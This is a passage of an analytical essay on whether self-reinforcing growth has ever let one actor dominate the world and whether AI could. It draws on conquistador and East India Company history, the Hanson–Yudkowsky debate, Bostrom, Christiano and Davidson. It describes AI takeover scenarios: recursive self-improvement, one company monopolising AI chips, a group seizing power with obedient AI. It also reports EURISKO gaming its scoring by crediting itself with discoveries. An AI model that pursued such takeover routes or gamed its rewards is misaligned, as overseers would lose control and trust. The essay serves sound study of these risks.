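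The followers caught up quickly. In 1860, by Bairoch's estimates in Macmillan, Britain manufactured three times as much per person as the United States and four times as much as Germany. By 1913 the United States was ahead and Germany had reached about three-quarters of the British level. Germany's total manufacturing output was larger than Britain's, at 14.8% of the world's output against 13.6%, according to the tables from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* that kwharbaugh (2005) reproduces. Figures from Fordham University show a wider gap, 17.7% to 14.0%.

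Germany overtook Britain mainly because it had more people. Broadberry and Burhop's *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II* finds that British and German factory workers were about equally productive from 1871 to 1938.

According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, labour productivity in American industry was already 50% higher than in Britain in 1870, and in manufacturing it was twice as high by the First World War. Britain's growth in output per person fell from about 2% a year to just over 1% after 1873, and to 0.84% in the years before 1914. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* describes a dispute over whether the United States overtook Britain in income per person in the early 20th century or several decades earlier.

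Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that power shifts toward countries that spread a general technology throughout their economies, as the United States did with machine tools and interchangeable parts. He questions the standard theory that a country rises by monopolising a few new industries. If he is right, a country that hoarded an invention could still lose to one that used it more widely.

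Alliances limited Britain well before its economy fell behind. When its American colonies rebelled in 1776, France, Spain and the Netherlands joined the war on their side, and Britain lost. Britain later helped assemble the coalitions that defeated Napoleon's France. These coalitions stopped would-be rulers by force, and they might have been needed even if every invention had spread to rivals immediately.

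### The United States after 1945

In 1950 the United States produced 27% of world output, three times Britain's peak share. Bairoch estimated its share of world manufacturing at about 45% in 1953, and The Wire's *Who Was Most Dominant in World Trade* puts its share of world trade just after the Second World War at 22%. The war had wrecked most of its competitors, and until 1949 no other country had an atomic bomb.

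This was probably the closest any state has come to dominance. But in 1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. Nobody knows how a war would have ended, and American leaders decided not to start one. Their restraint, which the economics of innovation does not explain, may be part of the reason no dominant actor emerged in those years.

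The United States then helped other countries to catch up. Maddison describes major American efforts to spread technology, encourage investment abroad and free up trade, starting in 1948 with the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe. The United States had good reason to help because it was competing with the Soviet Union, and a prosperous France or Japan made a stronger ally. From 1950 to 1973, American output rose 2.4-fold, western Europe's almost threefold and Japan's nearly eightfold, so the American share of world output fell to 22%.

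By 2022 the US share of world GDP was 15.5% after adjusting for price differences between countries, according to MDWiki's *List of countries by largest historical GDP*. This figure is comparable with Maddison's. The share was higher at market exchange rates, at 25.3%, because prices are higher in the United States than in most other countries.

### Europe as a group

No inventor or mill owner used industry to conquer the world, and no leading industrial country ever ruled more than part of it. Europe as a whole came much closer. It made 62% of the world's manufactured goods in 1900, and by a common estimate, European states and their former colonies controlled 84% of the world's land by 1914, up from 35% in 1800. People under colonial rule in India or the Congo could fairly say that a takeover had happened.

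Europe was not a single actor, though its states sometimes cooperated against outsiders. In 1884 and 1885 they met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory, and in 1900 six of them joined Japan and the United States in sending troops to put down the Boxer uprising in China. But the same powers later fought each other in two world wars. A single ruler of Europe could have combined these powers' armies and kept their weapons from everyone else.

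The rivalry made Europe more powerful, because states that fought one another so often had to match each other's ships and guns. Britain alone spent 63 years at war between 1688 and 1815. Ideas also spread much faster between London and Paris than from either city to Beijing. Europe as a whole could therefore pull ahead while its states stayed close to one another in power, much as Eurasia and Africa had once pulled ahead of the Americas.

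But rivalry also gave outsiders a choice of suppliers. Ethiopia bought rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Japan modeled its navy on Britain's and much of its army on those of France and Germany, and in 1905 it destroyed a Russian fleet with British-built battleships. In the Second World War, Japan took Britain's colonies in East Asia.

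That war also made the rest of the British Empire harder to keep. Britain borrowed from India to pay for fighting there, and by the end of the war it owed India more than $5 billion. It left India in 1947. In 1956 the United States forced Britain to withdraw from Egypt, and most of Britain's African colonies became independent within about a decade. The rivalry among powerful states that had helped to build the European empires also helped to end them.

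How well Hanson's claim holds depends heavily on the scale considered. Industry made some firms rich, some countries powerful and one continent close to dominant. The claim still holds for single actors, but anyone outside the leading group has little reason to find that reassuring.

### Small forces that took over empires

An actor can become powerful through conquest as well as growth. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay by an AI risk researcher, describes three cases from the early 1500s in which small groups conquered far larger opponents.

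Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, took him hostage and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and he seized major ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years.

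Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly better. Many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He thinks experience mattered more, because the Spanish and Portuguese had dealt with many unfamiliar peoples, while the Aztecs and Incas had never faced anyone like them. The conquistadors could also exploit local quarrels. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, many of whom hated Aztec rule.

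Readers replied that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and, according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, mattered as much as Spanish arms and strategy in the fall of the capital. In Peru, an epidemic (probably also smallpox) had killed the previous emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Kokotajlo answers that Cortés had already made considerable progress before smallpox arrived, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that Afonso had no help from disease.

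The dispute is partly about what happens to a state that loses most of its people. If losing 90% of them cut its strength by 90%, the Incas would still have outnumbered Pizarro's men many thousands to one. But the deaths of generals, officials and farmers can destroy a state's ability to fight. The history of Africa suggests that disease was very important. Malaria killed many Europeans there, and they controlled little of the tropical interior until the late 19th century, when quinine gave them some protection.

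Afonso is the best evidence that small forces could win without disease, though he achieved less than Kokotajlo suggests. He held ports instead of whole countries, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed, which left the Red Sea route open to other merchants. Invaders could also lose when their opponents acquired the same advantage in time. The Mapuche of southern Chile captured Spanish horses, learned to fight on them, and stayed independent for almost three centuries.

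In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as mostly persuading people to obey. A conqueror wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them in the next one. This loop mostly redirects existing power, so it can work much faster than economic growth. Cortés took over an empire in two years, while an actor with 0.01% of world output and a steady growth advantage of ten percentage points a year would need about 90 years to reach half of world output.

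Growth loops had still helped make this possible. The ships, guns and steel came from the much larger pool of ideas in Eurasia and Africa, and smallpox had spread among that region's dense populations. But Spain's economy had not outgrown the others. By Maddison's rough figures, Spain produced 1.9% of world output in 1500, 2.3% in 1600 and 2.1% in 1700. Latin America's output fell by almost half in the century after Columbus, mainly because so many people died. Even if Spain had owned everything produced in Latin America in 1600, their combined output would have been only 3.4% of the world total.

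The conquerors did not keep control for long. The king of Spain curtailed Cortés's power, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. Pizarro's followers fought one another, and rivals killed him. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk notes that the Spanish ruled through much of the existing local power structure. They took over systems of tribute and forced labour, and imposed more direct control slowly.

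### The East India Company

The East India Company is the hardest case, because it was a firm. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and for 150 years it mainly traded and held a few fortified ports. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000. Clive had made a secret deal with one of the enemy's commanders, who kept his troops out of the fighting.

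In 1765 the Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and this started a powerful loop. Taxes paid for soldiers, most of them Indian, and the soldiers conquered more land to tax. By the early 19th century the Company had around 200,000 troops. By 1820 British-controlled territory in India had about 100 million people, roughly half the population of the subcontinent. If they produced half of its output, the Company governed about 8% of the world economy, more than Britain itself produced and a far larger share than Amazon has today. (The Company collected only part of that output as tax, so it was much less rich than this comparison implies.)

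The East India Company conquered without the help from disease that Cortés had. It could find local allies and borrow from Indian bankers because the Mughal Empire was breaking up and its successor states fought one another. The Company used the money from conquest mainly to pay for more conquest, and its success didn't depend much on making India more productive. Ideas for India's *Falling behind* reports that Indian output per person grew slowly until the end of the 19th century.

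The British government, not economic competition, stopped this loop, and it could do so because it was stronger than the Company. The Company depended on the government for its charter and for the support of the Royal Navy and regular British troops, and when it ran short of money in 1772 it had to ask for a loan. Parliament used the opportunity to regulate it, put it under closer government supervision in 1784, and later ended its trading monopolies. By the time of the great Indian rebellion of 1857, the Company ruled a subcontinent, and after the rebellion the Crown took over its territories.

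### Are states merging into one?

Over the very long run, political power has become more concentrated. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measures this with an "effective number" of independent political units, which gives large units more weight:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one unit's share of the world's land or people. For example, four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land count as three. By land area, the effective number of units fell from nearly a million to 24 over 5,000 years, counting small early bands as separate units. By population, it fell from about 1,000 to 15.

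Taagepera attributes the trend to technology that let rulers coordinate more people over longer distances. Two of Hanson's loops, cheaper transport and cheaper records, are examples. They made much larger states possible, though they may not have produced a dominant actor.

If the trend continued, the world would have a single state around the year 4000, but that forecast deserves little confidence. In Taagepera's model, the figure for population should be about the square root of the figure for area, which would make it 5 instead of 15. Large states also keep breaking up. The median large state has stayed above half its peak size for about 130 years, a duration that has not changed in five millennia, and the states that grow fastest tend to shrink soonest.

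Kokotajlo's audience asked why no empire had ever covered the world if conquest makes further conquest easier. He suggested that communication becomes harder over long distances and that an empire's people become less united as outside enemies seem weaker. One commenter noted that pre-modern empires rarely grew far beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongols reached about 110 million and then split within a generation. Such difficulties do limit an empire's size, but technology can raise the limit. With the help of steamships and telegraphs, Britain later ruled nearly four times as many people as the Mongols had.

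Hanson's observation is correct about control. Since 1820, no state has produced even a third of world output, except perhaps China at the start of that period, and none has been able to defeat all the others together. The leaking of ideas only partly explains this. Rival armies, governments' authority over companies, the difficulty of holding large empires together and some restraint also contributed.

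### How incomes drew apart

No single actor became dominant, but the gains from industry spread unevenly. Average income in what Maddison called the Western countries, a group that includes Japan, was 1.9 times as high as in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times as high by 2000. Incomes outside the West still rose about fivefold, but their growth started later and was slower.

At first, some countries also declined in absolute terms. Bairoch estimates that manufacturing output per person fell by more than two-thirds in India between 1750 and 1913, and by more than 60% in China. Cheap factory cloth put many Indian weavers out of work, and Britain did not let India protect them with high tariffs. Ideas for India argues that this had little effect on average living standards, because industrial exports had never exceeded 5% of India's output and most people farmed.

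Such gaps lasted even though nonrival ideas should make them temporary. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) explains why by separating when a technology arrives from how much people use it. Suppose two countries install their first telephone lines in 1890 and 1930. The second country's adoption lag is 40 years longer. If its telephone use also levels off at 5 lines per 100 people while the first country reaches 50, it uses the technology a tenth as intensively, and this gap can remain long after everyone knows how telephones work.

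They estimate both gaps for 25 major technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. Lags averaged 42 years, about the same as in Comin's earlier study with Bart Hobijn, and shrank most in poor countries. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones, and this gap, unlike the lags, was wider for recent inventions than for old ones. Slow arrival explains much of the divergence in incomes in the 19th century, as unequal use does in the 20th.

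When Comin and Mestieri put these patterns into a growth model, the income gap widens by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, which they describe as 75% of the actual 3.9-fold increase. Poor countries may use fewer telephones because they are poor, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Comin and Mestieri allow for this by assuming that demand for technology rises in proportion to income, and their results hold up under other assumptions. But they do not try to explain why technology use diverged across countries.

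One possible reason, Mokyr suggests, is that skilled people are more productive near others like them, so countries that already have many of them attract more. This effect, which also makes cities grow, can keep whole countries behind even when everyone has access to the same ideas. If poor countries mainly lacked skilled people, he writes, engineers should earn high pay there and move in from Germany and Japan, as British engineers once moved to the Continent. Instead, engineers from Asia and Africa mostly move to the West when they can.

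### Catching up

Countries behind the leaders can also grow faster than the leaders do, because adopting a proven method is usually easier than inventing one. Economists call this catch-up growth. Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, write that it became possible once north-west Europe had begun modern growth. For a long time, it happened mainly in Western countries and Japan.

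China is the largest recent example. Its income per person was 24% of the world average in 1980, 56% in 2000 and 103% in 2010, according to The Globalist's *12 Facts on China's Economic History*. Over those 30 years, its income per person grew almost five percentage points a year faster than the world average. In 2014 its economy became the world's largest after adjusting for price differences between countries, though it still produced less than a fifth of world output.

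Catch-up growth has extended beyond China. In *Converging to Convergence* (2021), Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You compared countries, counting each one equally regardless of population. They found that poor countries fell behind rich ones by about 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, but closed the gap by about 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. Part of the change came from slower growth in rich countries.

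At 0.7% a year, a country with a sixteenth of rich-country income would take about a century to reach a quarter of it. Even this slow progress is uncertain. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa has hardly grown since the mid-2010s, and in 2024 the World Bank expected about a quarter of developing economies to end the year poorer than in 2019.

The record on income is therefore much worse than the record on control. Hanson's claim that gains have spread "increasingly equally" might hold if one compares industry with farming, which displaced most hunter-gatherers. It does not describe the first two centuries of industry, when the gap between rich and poor countries nearly quadrupled. The narrowing since about 2000 shows that ideas can eventually raise incomes far from where they began, but several generations in poor countries died before this happened.

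## Whether the historical record is a fair guide to new loops

In his post *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* (2008), Hanson expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide, but he never claimed that every future growth loop must spread its gains. He allowed for an exception if the new barriers to sharing information were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than like those around farming and industry. The post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in their debate book, gives the same four loops that Sotala later listed, so the examples are Hanson's own.

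Whether new loops will share the features of old ones depends on which past events they resemble. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about most of the history but disagreed about which parts of it to use as a guide to new loops.

### Why Hanson chose farming and industry

Hanson picked farming and industry because they changed the growth rate of the world economy more than anything else in the last 10,000 years. Latecomers gained from both. Germany and the United States learned from British industry and then overtook it, and the regions where farming began have no special power today.

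Farming fits his case less well than industry. Crops spread through Europe largely because the people who grew them moved there. Ancient DNA shows that Europe's early farmers descended mostly from migrants from what is now Turkey, and much less from local hunters who had learned to farm.

Hanson also had a general rule to test ideas "near" and apply them "far". When companies asked him whether betting markets could forecast the distant future, he said yes, but told them to check the method on questions that would soon have answers. Because theories are easy to invent, he likewise preferred those that had already worked where evidence was plentiful. Economists had spent decades testing ideas about growth and innovation, while Yudkowsky relied mostly on his own concepts.

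Yudkowsky objected that AI was too unlike farming for the comparison to help. Hanson replied that similarity depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hammer and a mask may be similar as wall decorations but very different as tools. How knowledge of an innovation spreads is what matters for who gains from it, and a plough and a computer program may be comparable in that respect.

Hanson later illustrated his view with the example of industry, which took thousands of inventions and thousands of people in many places. People in the year 1000 who knew that industry was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it involved iron and coal might have pictured one blacksmith forging it alone and the whole town bowing to him. Hanson thought intelligence was similar to industry, because it consists of being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised parts. In nine years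 as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice of overall design make a huge difference.

The blacksmith illustrates Hanson's view well but does little to support it, because anyone who thinks a few deep insights could produce a powerful mind will deny that intelligence is like industry.

Yudkowsky also doubted that past data could settle which theory to apply. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every couple of years. That pace might have depended on the passage of time, on rising investment, or on what researchers can do when they think at human speed. All three explanations fit the same data, but they lead to different forecasts if researchers think a thousand times faster.

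*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what rule determines when a trend applies. The usual pace of economic change doesn't help predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, but people know this only because they already understand roughly what bombs do. A commenter on the post complains that it offers no other basis for estimating rates of change.

The objection weakens Hanson's forecast of how fast output will double in the next era, because that forecast mostly extends a past pattern. It is less effective against his expectation that gains will spread. He expects this because ideas leak, and people can check whether that explanation applies to a new technology.

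### The origin of life and of human minds

Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the two events that he counted as takeovers.

| Event | Could outsiders copy it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | No | One form of life left no trace of any other |
| Human minds | Hardly at all | One species came to dominate the rest |
| Farming | Partly | Many peoples farmed, and displaced many hunters |
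| Industry | Yes, often within decades | Several rival industrial powers |

When the first molecule began copying itself, he pointed out, there was no other replicator for it to share improvements with. No earlier trend would have helped anyone predict its appearance. Stars and mountains had existed for billions of years, and none had passed on its characteristics to others.

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about the rise of human minds between two observers who have never seen intelligence at work. The Believer predicts that brains with language will one day design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic finds this absurd, since evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years to produce anything so complex. The Skeptic adds that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with these new creatures, so chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The dialogue is Yudkowsky's counterpart to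 the blacksmith story and has the same weakness, because each draws its lesson from a case that the author already knew would support it.

Hanson accepted that humans had left the other apes far behind, but he thought the reason supported his view. A useful gene in early humans could not spread to chimpanzees, so it spread only as humans themselves spread. Humans could also copy one another, and he saw it as a good sign for the future that information was leaking more easily.

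Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a fuller version of this argument from Hanson's book. Human and ape brains differ only modestly, Hanson writes there, and at first the difference let humans innovate faster but not perform better directly. Humans won mainly by sharing culture, which may have a threshold. Below it, a species keeps losing what it learns. (A reader complains that Hanson's sources often support his claims less strongly than he suggests, and Muehlhauser agrees.)

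A simple calculation shows how a small difference in copying could matter so much. Suppose a group invents 10 skills per generation and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, it ends up with about 20 skills, because by then it forgets as many as it invents. At 90% it ends up with 100, and at 99% it ends up with 1,000, fifty times as many as at 50% with the same rate of invention.

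This explanation doesn't require human brains to be vastly better than ape brains, which helps Hanson. But it also helps Yudkowsky, because if a modest change in mental design once carried a species past a threshold that its relatives could not cross, another change might do the same. Hanson has to reply that the rivals of any new AI would already be past the old threshold, with a large shared culture to draw on, and that there is no second threshold ahead.

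Yudkowsky thought a new barrier was likely. An AI that could rewrite itself could use an improved way of storing memories, but a person could not install it in a human brain. Hanson asked why other AIs would not soon have it too. The memory example is a reason people might fall behind AIs, while Hanson was asking whether AIs would fall behind one another. Yudkowsky himself noted that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep up with one another than that people will keep up with them. A group could leave everyone else far behind without any one member becoming dominant, as happened with Europe's empires.

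### Loops that improve the inventor

Every loop from farming onwards ran on roughly the same human brain. Yudkowsky thought this made all of them poor guides to a loop that improves the brain itself. Writing and science changed how people used their brains, but not the basic design that evolution had produced. An AI asked to find a better way to store memories might be working on the method it uses to think. If it succeeded, it would be better at its next task, including improving itself again.

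He did not think every improvement to the mind would break with the past. If drug companies introduced a series of pills, each worth five IQ points, he could well believe that the economy would simply double every seven years or so. Mild loops of this kind have already happened. Richer countries fed and schooled their children better, and average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the 20th century. Psychologists disagree about how much of this was a real gain in ability, but no country pulled away from the rest as a result.

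Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory that changes to the process of improvement matter most. If so, growth should have sped up most when those changes happened. Yudkowsky's examples were cells and sex in evolution, and writing and science in human history. Hanson listed five major events in the early fossil record and found that perhaps two fitted the theory. In human history, the arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to speed up growth by similar amounts, although only the first involved a new kind of mind. He doubted that writing caused farming or that scientific thinking alone caused industry.

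Yudkowsky replied that growth is a poor measure of this kind of progress. In his example, a new type of wolf might hunt 20% better but need 10% more food. It would replace the old type, yet the land might then support fewer wolves. This is a fair point about evolution, but it separates the theory from the data that could have counted against it. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky could connect his ideas to some other data if not to the historical record.

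They also disagreed about how hard it is to improve a mind. Hanson thought being able to change one's own design was very different from knowing which changes would help. Inventors also tend to take the easy gains first. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had shown no sign of running out of gains on the way to humans. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and the later steps in human evolution did not take longer and longer. Hanson thought this was far too little evidence to rule out diminishing returns. The evidence does suggest that evolution could still find better brains, but it doesn't show how quickly a mind could find them by studying itself.

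### EURISKO

Both men discussed an early experiment called EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The program solved problems using rules of thumb and could also rewrite those rules. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It could also change the rules it used for changing rules. Yudkowsky called it more recursive than either people or natural selection.

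EURISKO had some successes. Lenat applied it to chip design and to a war game called Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. The program had never played a human, but its fleet won the American championship in 1981. The organisers changed the game's rules, and it won again in 1982. But Lenat regularly went through the program's results and removed bad rules, and he credited himself with about 60% of the win.

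Self-improvement could also go wrong. One new rule earned a very high score by finding valuable discoveries and listing itself as one of their discoverers. Eventually the program's changes led to few further ones, and Lenat could not restart the process.

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had stalled because it made changes blindly or by simple procedures, without the insight to see which were promising. Lenat blamed a lack of knowledge, and Hanson found this plausible. In their view, AI learned slowly because it knew so little, and a program's design mattered less than people thought. So in 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand until the system knew enough to learn for itself. Yudkowsky thought this was hopeless. He said that Cyc's facts were only labels, and that almost no understanding would remain if someone replaced every English word in them with a random string.

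The stall alone does not show who was right, since a program lacking either insight or knowledge would have stopped. Later events partly support both sides. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023, and it never came close to educating itself as he had hoped. But the AI systems that succeeded had learned from enormous amounts of text, so knowledge mattered a great deal, even though researchers first had to find designs that could learn it.

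EURISKO is also weak evidence about more capable programs. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in layers in Chicago in 1942. Any chain reaction would have died out with 56 layers, but with 57, each split atom led on average to 1.0006 more, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. Earlier failures would not have shown that the next layer was safe. Fermi knew where the threshold was because he had measured how the reaction grew as the pile got bigger and calculated when it would sustain itself. Researchers could learn more from measuring how much each improvement in an AI contributes to the next than from counting how many programs have stalled.

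### How much can a few cases show?

Even if farming and industry are the right comparisons, there are only two of them, or three with the arrival of humans. If each such transition had a 30% chance of making one actor dominant, three in a row would still produce no dominant actor about a third of the time. Showing from the count alone that the chance was below 1%, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 transitions without a dominant actor. Hanson's very low estimate for a sudden AI takeover must therefore come mostly from his explanation of how innovation works.

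Hanson was less certain that his series of growth eras would continue. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it did not, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

The sample is much larger if it includes every invention. Inventors have taken out millions of patents, and no patent has given its owner control of the world. But patents are a fair guide only if a new loop resembles an ordinary invention. If it resembles the origin of life or of human minds, there are only two relevant cases, and both had a runaway winner.

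Evidence from beyond Earth is inconclusive. Hanson thought the apparent emptiness of the universe suggested that explosive growth was rare. Yudkowsky explained the same emptiness by supposing that life rarely begins, in which case we can infer little from it about what intelligent life does later.

Another problem is that a permanent takeover could happen only once, so anyone who asks about it beforehand will find no earlier example, however likely it is. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly dismisses the lack of precedent on the grounds that an intelligence explosion would be a unique event.

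This problem would be worse if the question were about extinction, which would leave nobody to look back on it. If a Roman emperor had conquered the world for good, historians might still be around to describe it, so the absence of any such conquest is evidence about past loops. Near misses are evidence too, because a permanent takeover would not have hidden those that came before it. The closest cases, such as the United States in 1945 and the East India Company, owed at least as much to war as to self-reinforcing growth.

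Hanson's original reply to Yudkowsky still holds despite these limits, since it needed only one counterexample. The events Yudkowsky chose also fit Hanson's explanation, which is more useful than a count of cases. One side pulled far ahead when outsiders could not copy an advance, as with life, human minds and the long isolation of the Americas, and leads stayed smaller when they could. Hanson worked out this explanation after the fact, and armies and governments also held leaders back, but it is still a reason to check whether outsiders can copy the advances in a new loop.

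Speed is part of that check. Farming reached Britain roughly 5,000 years after it began in the Middle East, a delay of between five and six doublings of the world economy at the farming era's pace. Industrial technologies took about 45 years on average to reach other countries, or three doublings at a recent pace. Copying has therefore sped up at least as much as growth has. Hanson expected output in the next era to double every week to month. At one doubling a month, a delay of three doublings would last three months, and a leader would grow about 4,000-fold while a rival spent a year catching up.

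## Whether AI could let one company or country outgrow the rest

A company that wants to do more research normally has to hire people. They take more than twenty years to raise and educate, mostly at other people's expense, and they can leave for a competitor. If AI could do the research, the company could instead buy computer chips and run more copies of its best AI researcher within hours. The copies could find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more copies or smarter ones, and the company could sell some of their work to pay for more chips. Much of the growth loop that used to run through universities, suppliers and rivals would then run inside one company.

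In Yudkowsky's terms, this could push k above 1 for a single laboratory, which Engelbart's tools never did. The effect depends largely on how much of the work AI takes over. If writing code takes up half of a researcher's time and AI does it instantly, research goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The laboratory would still buy its chips, electricity and machinery from outside.

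### Bostrom and Christiano

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a single winner in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described an AI system's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply the effort. Past a point he called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort that goes into the next. Progress then speeds up unless further improvements become harder just as quickly.

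Whether the front-runner wins depends on how long an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past races for technologies such as the atomic bomb and satellites, the second country typically succeeded a few months to a few years after the first. If the change in AI took days, a lead of a few months would be more than enough. If it took decades, several projects would go through it together. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible for anything in between. He also expected an AI project to avoid some of the troubles of large organisations, such as employees quarrelling and leaking secrets, because copies of one AI could all share its goals.

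Paul Christiano argued for a broader and more competitive transition in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Many people are trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds a system that transforms research, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, and others will already be making money from it. The front-runner would then face rivals with nearly equal systems, in an economy that was already growing very fast. (Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, so Christiano was not predicting a calm transition.)

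The jump from chimpanzees to humans seems to count against Christiano's view. He answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it is no surprise that they were nearly useless at it until a late change made a large difference. AI developers, however, try to make every generation of their systems useful. This is a good reason to expect fewer sudden jumps in AI, although developers could still overlook something important for years and then find it.

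### Could one country outgrow the world?

Davidson's earlier work dealt with growth in the world as a whole. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, he asks how unevenly AI might divide that growth. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for enough technology and other advantages to dominate the world completely. Davidson asks whether a country could get one through growth alone, without military action. He calls his conclusions tentative.

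He assumes AI that can do physical work, through robots, as well as mental work. A country could then turn its output into more labour, much as ancient farmers did by feeding more children, but far more quickly. In his simplest model each country's output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant (unrelated to Yudkowsky's k). The larger economy's lead keeps widening, as in the earlier two-actor illustration with no leak.

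Trade changes which economy counts as the larger one. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to go it alone, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind. Davidson's equation also gives how much growth this takes, if the rest of the world acts as one trading bloc:

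| Leader's starting share | Leader's growth by the time it has 90% | Rest of the world's growth |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 196-fold | 23-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold | 1.6-fold |

A country that only just passes the threshold has to sustain the process for a very long time, during which many things could interrupt it.

Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States past half of world output, to about 70%. The estimate works if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. But on Maddison's figures, Britain's share rose eightfold only if one counts from 1500, when it was about 1.1%. From 1700 to 1870 it roughly tripled. If the American ratio tripled from 1:3, the United States would produce exactly half of world output.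 Starting from its price-adjusted share of 15.5%, it would produce a little over a third.

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc could start sooner. But its members would have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold such a group together, and he points out that a single country's government can stop half its economy from breaking away.

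Cutting off trade would hurt even a leader with more than half of world output. No country makes everything that advanced chips require, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes, for illustration, that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what was left, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover its original output in about 19 months. It might therefore get favourable terms of trade just by threatening a break. But a break might hurt the leader more than others, since the country with the best AI could depend on foreign chip-making more than foreigners depended on its AI.

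### Copying the leader

Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, that followers can copy the leader. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to answer. Davidson says the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can train their own models on its outputs. Rivals can also take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

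To stop all this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, lowering the country's output now to raise its share of world output later. Davidson doubts that the United States would do so in ordinary circumstances. He can imagine it if a small group seized power there and used obedient AI to run the government, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states.

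Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so he expects much of the new production to happen abroad. For example, American AI might teach German workers to make robots in a German factory. If several AI companies competed for the work, the factory's owners could keep most of the gain. The first robots would then build the next ones in Germany, where the government could tax them.

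However, rivals could find it harder to copy a leader's research once AI does it. AIs running in a guarded data centre would not change jobs or talk to friends at other firms, so a rival would have to steal the model or reverse-engineer the leader's products. That would remove one of the main channels that kept earlier leads short, though rivals could still imitate the leader or make the same discoveries independently.

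A lead that arose this way might still be temporary, because followers would catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to find. Davidson worries that the leader could first claim resources that others then couldn't use. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the solar system while it was ahead could stay ahead permanently. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space.

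### What a single company would need

Forethought considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company is easier to coordinate than a country and can refuse any trade that helps its rivals. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and using the lead to buy up most of the world's AI chips. But pouring concrete and making steel also take physical equipment, so the company would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up.

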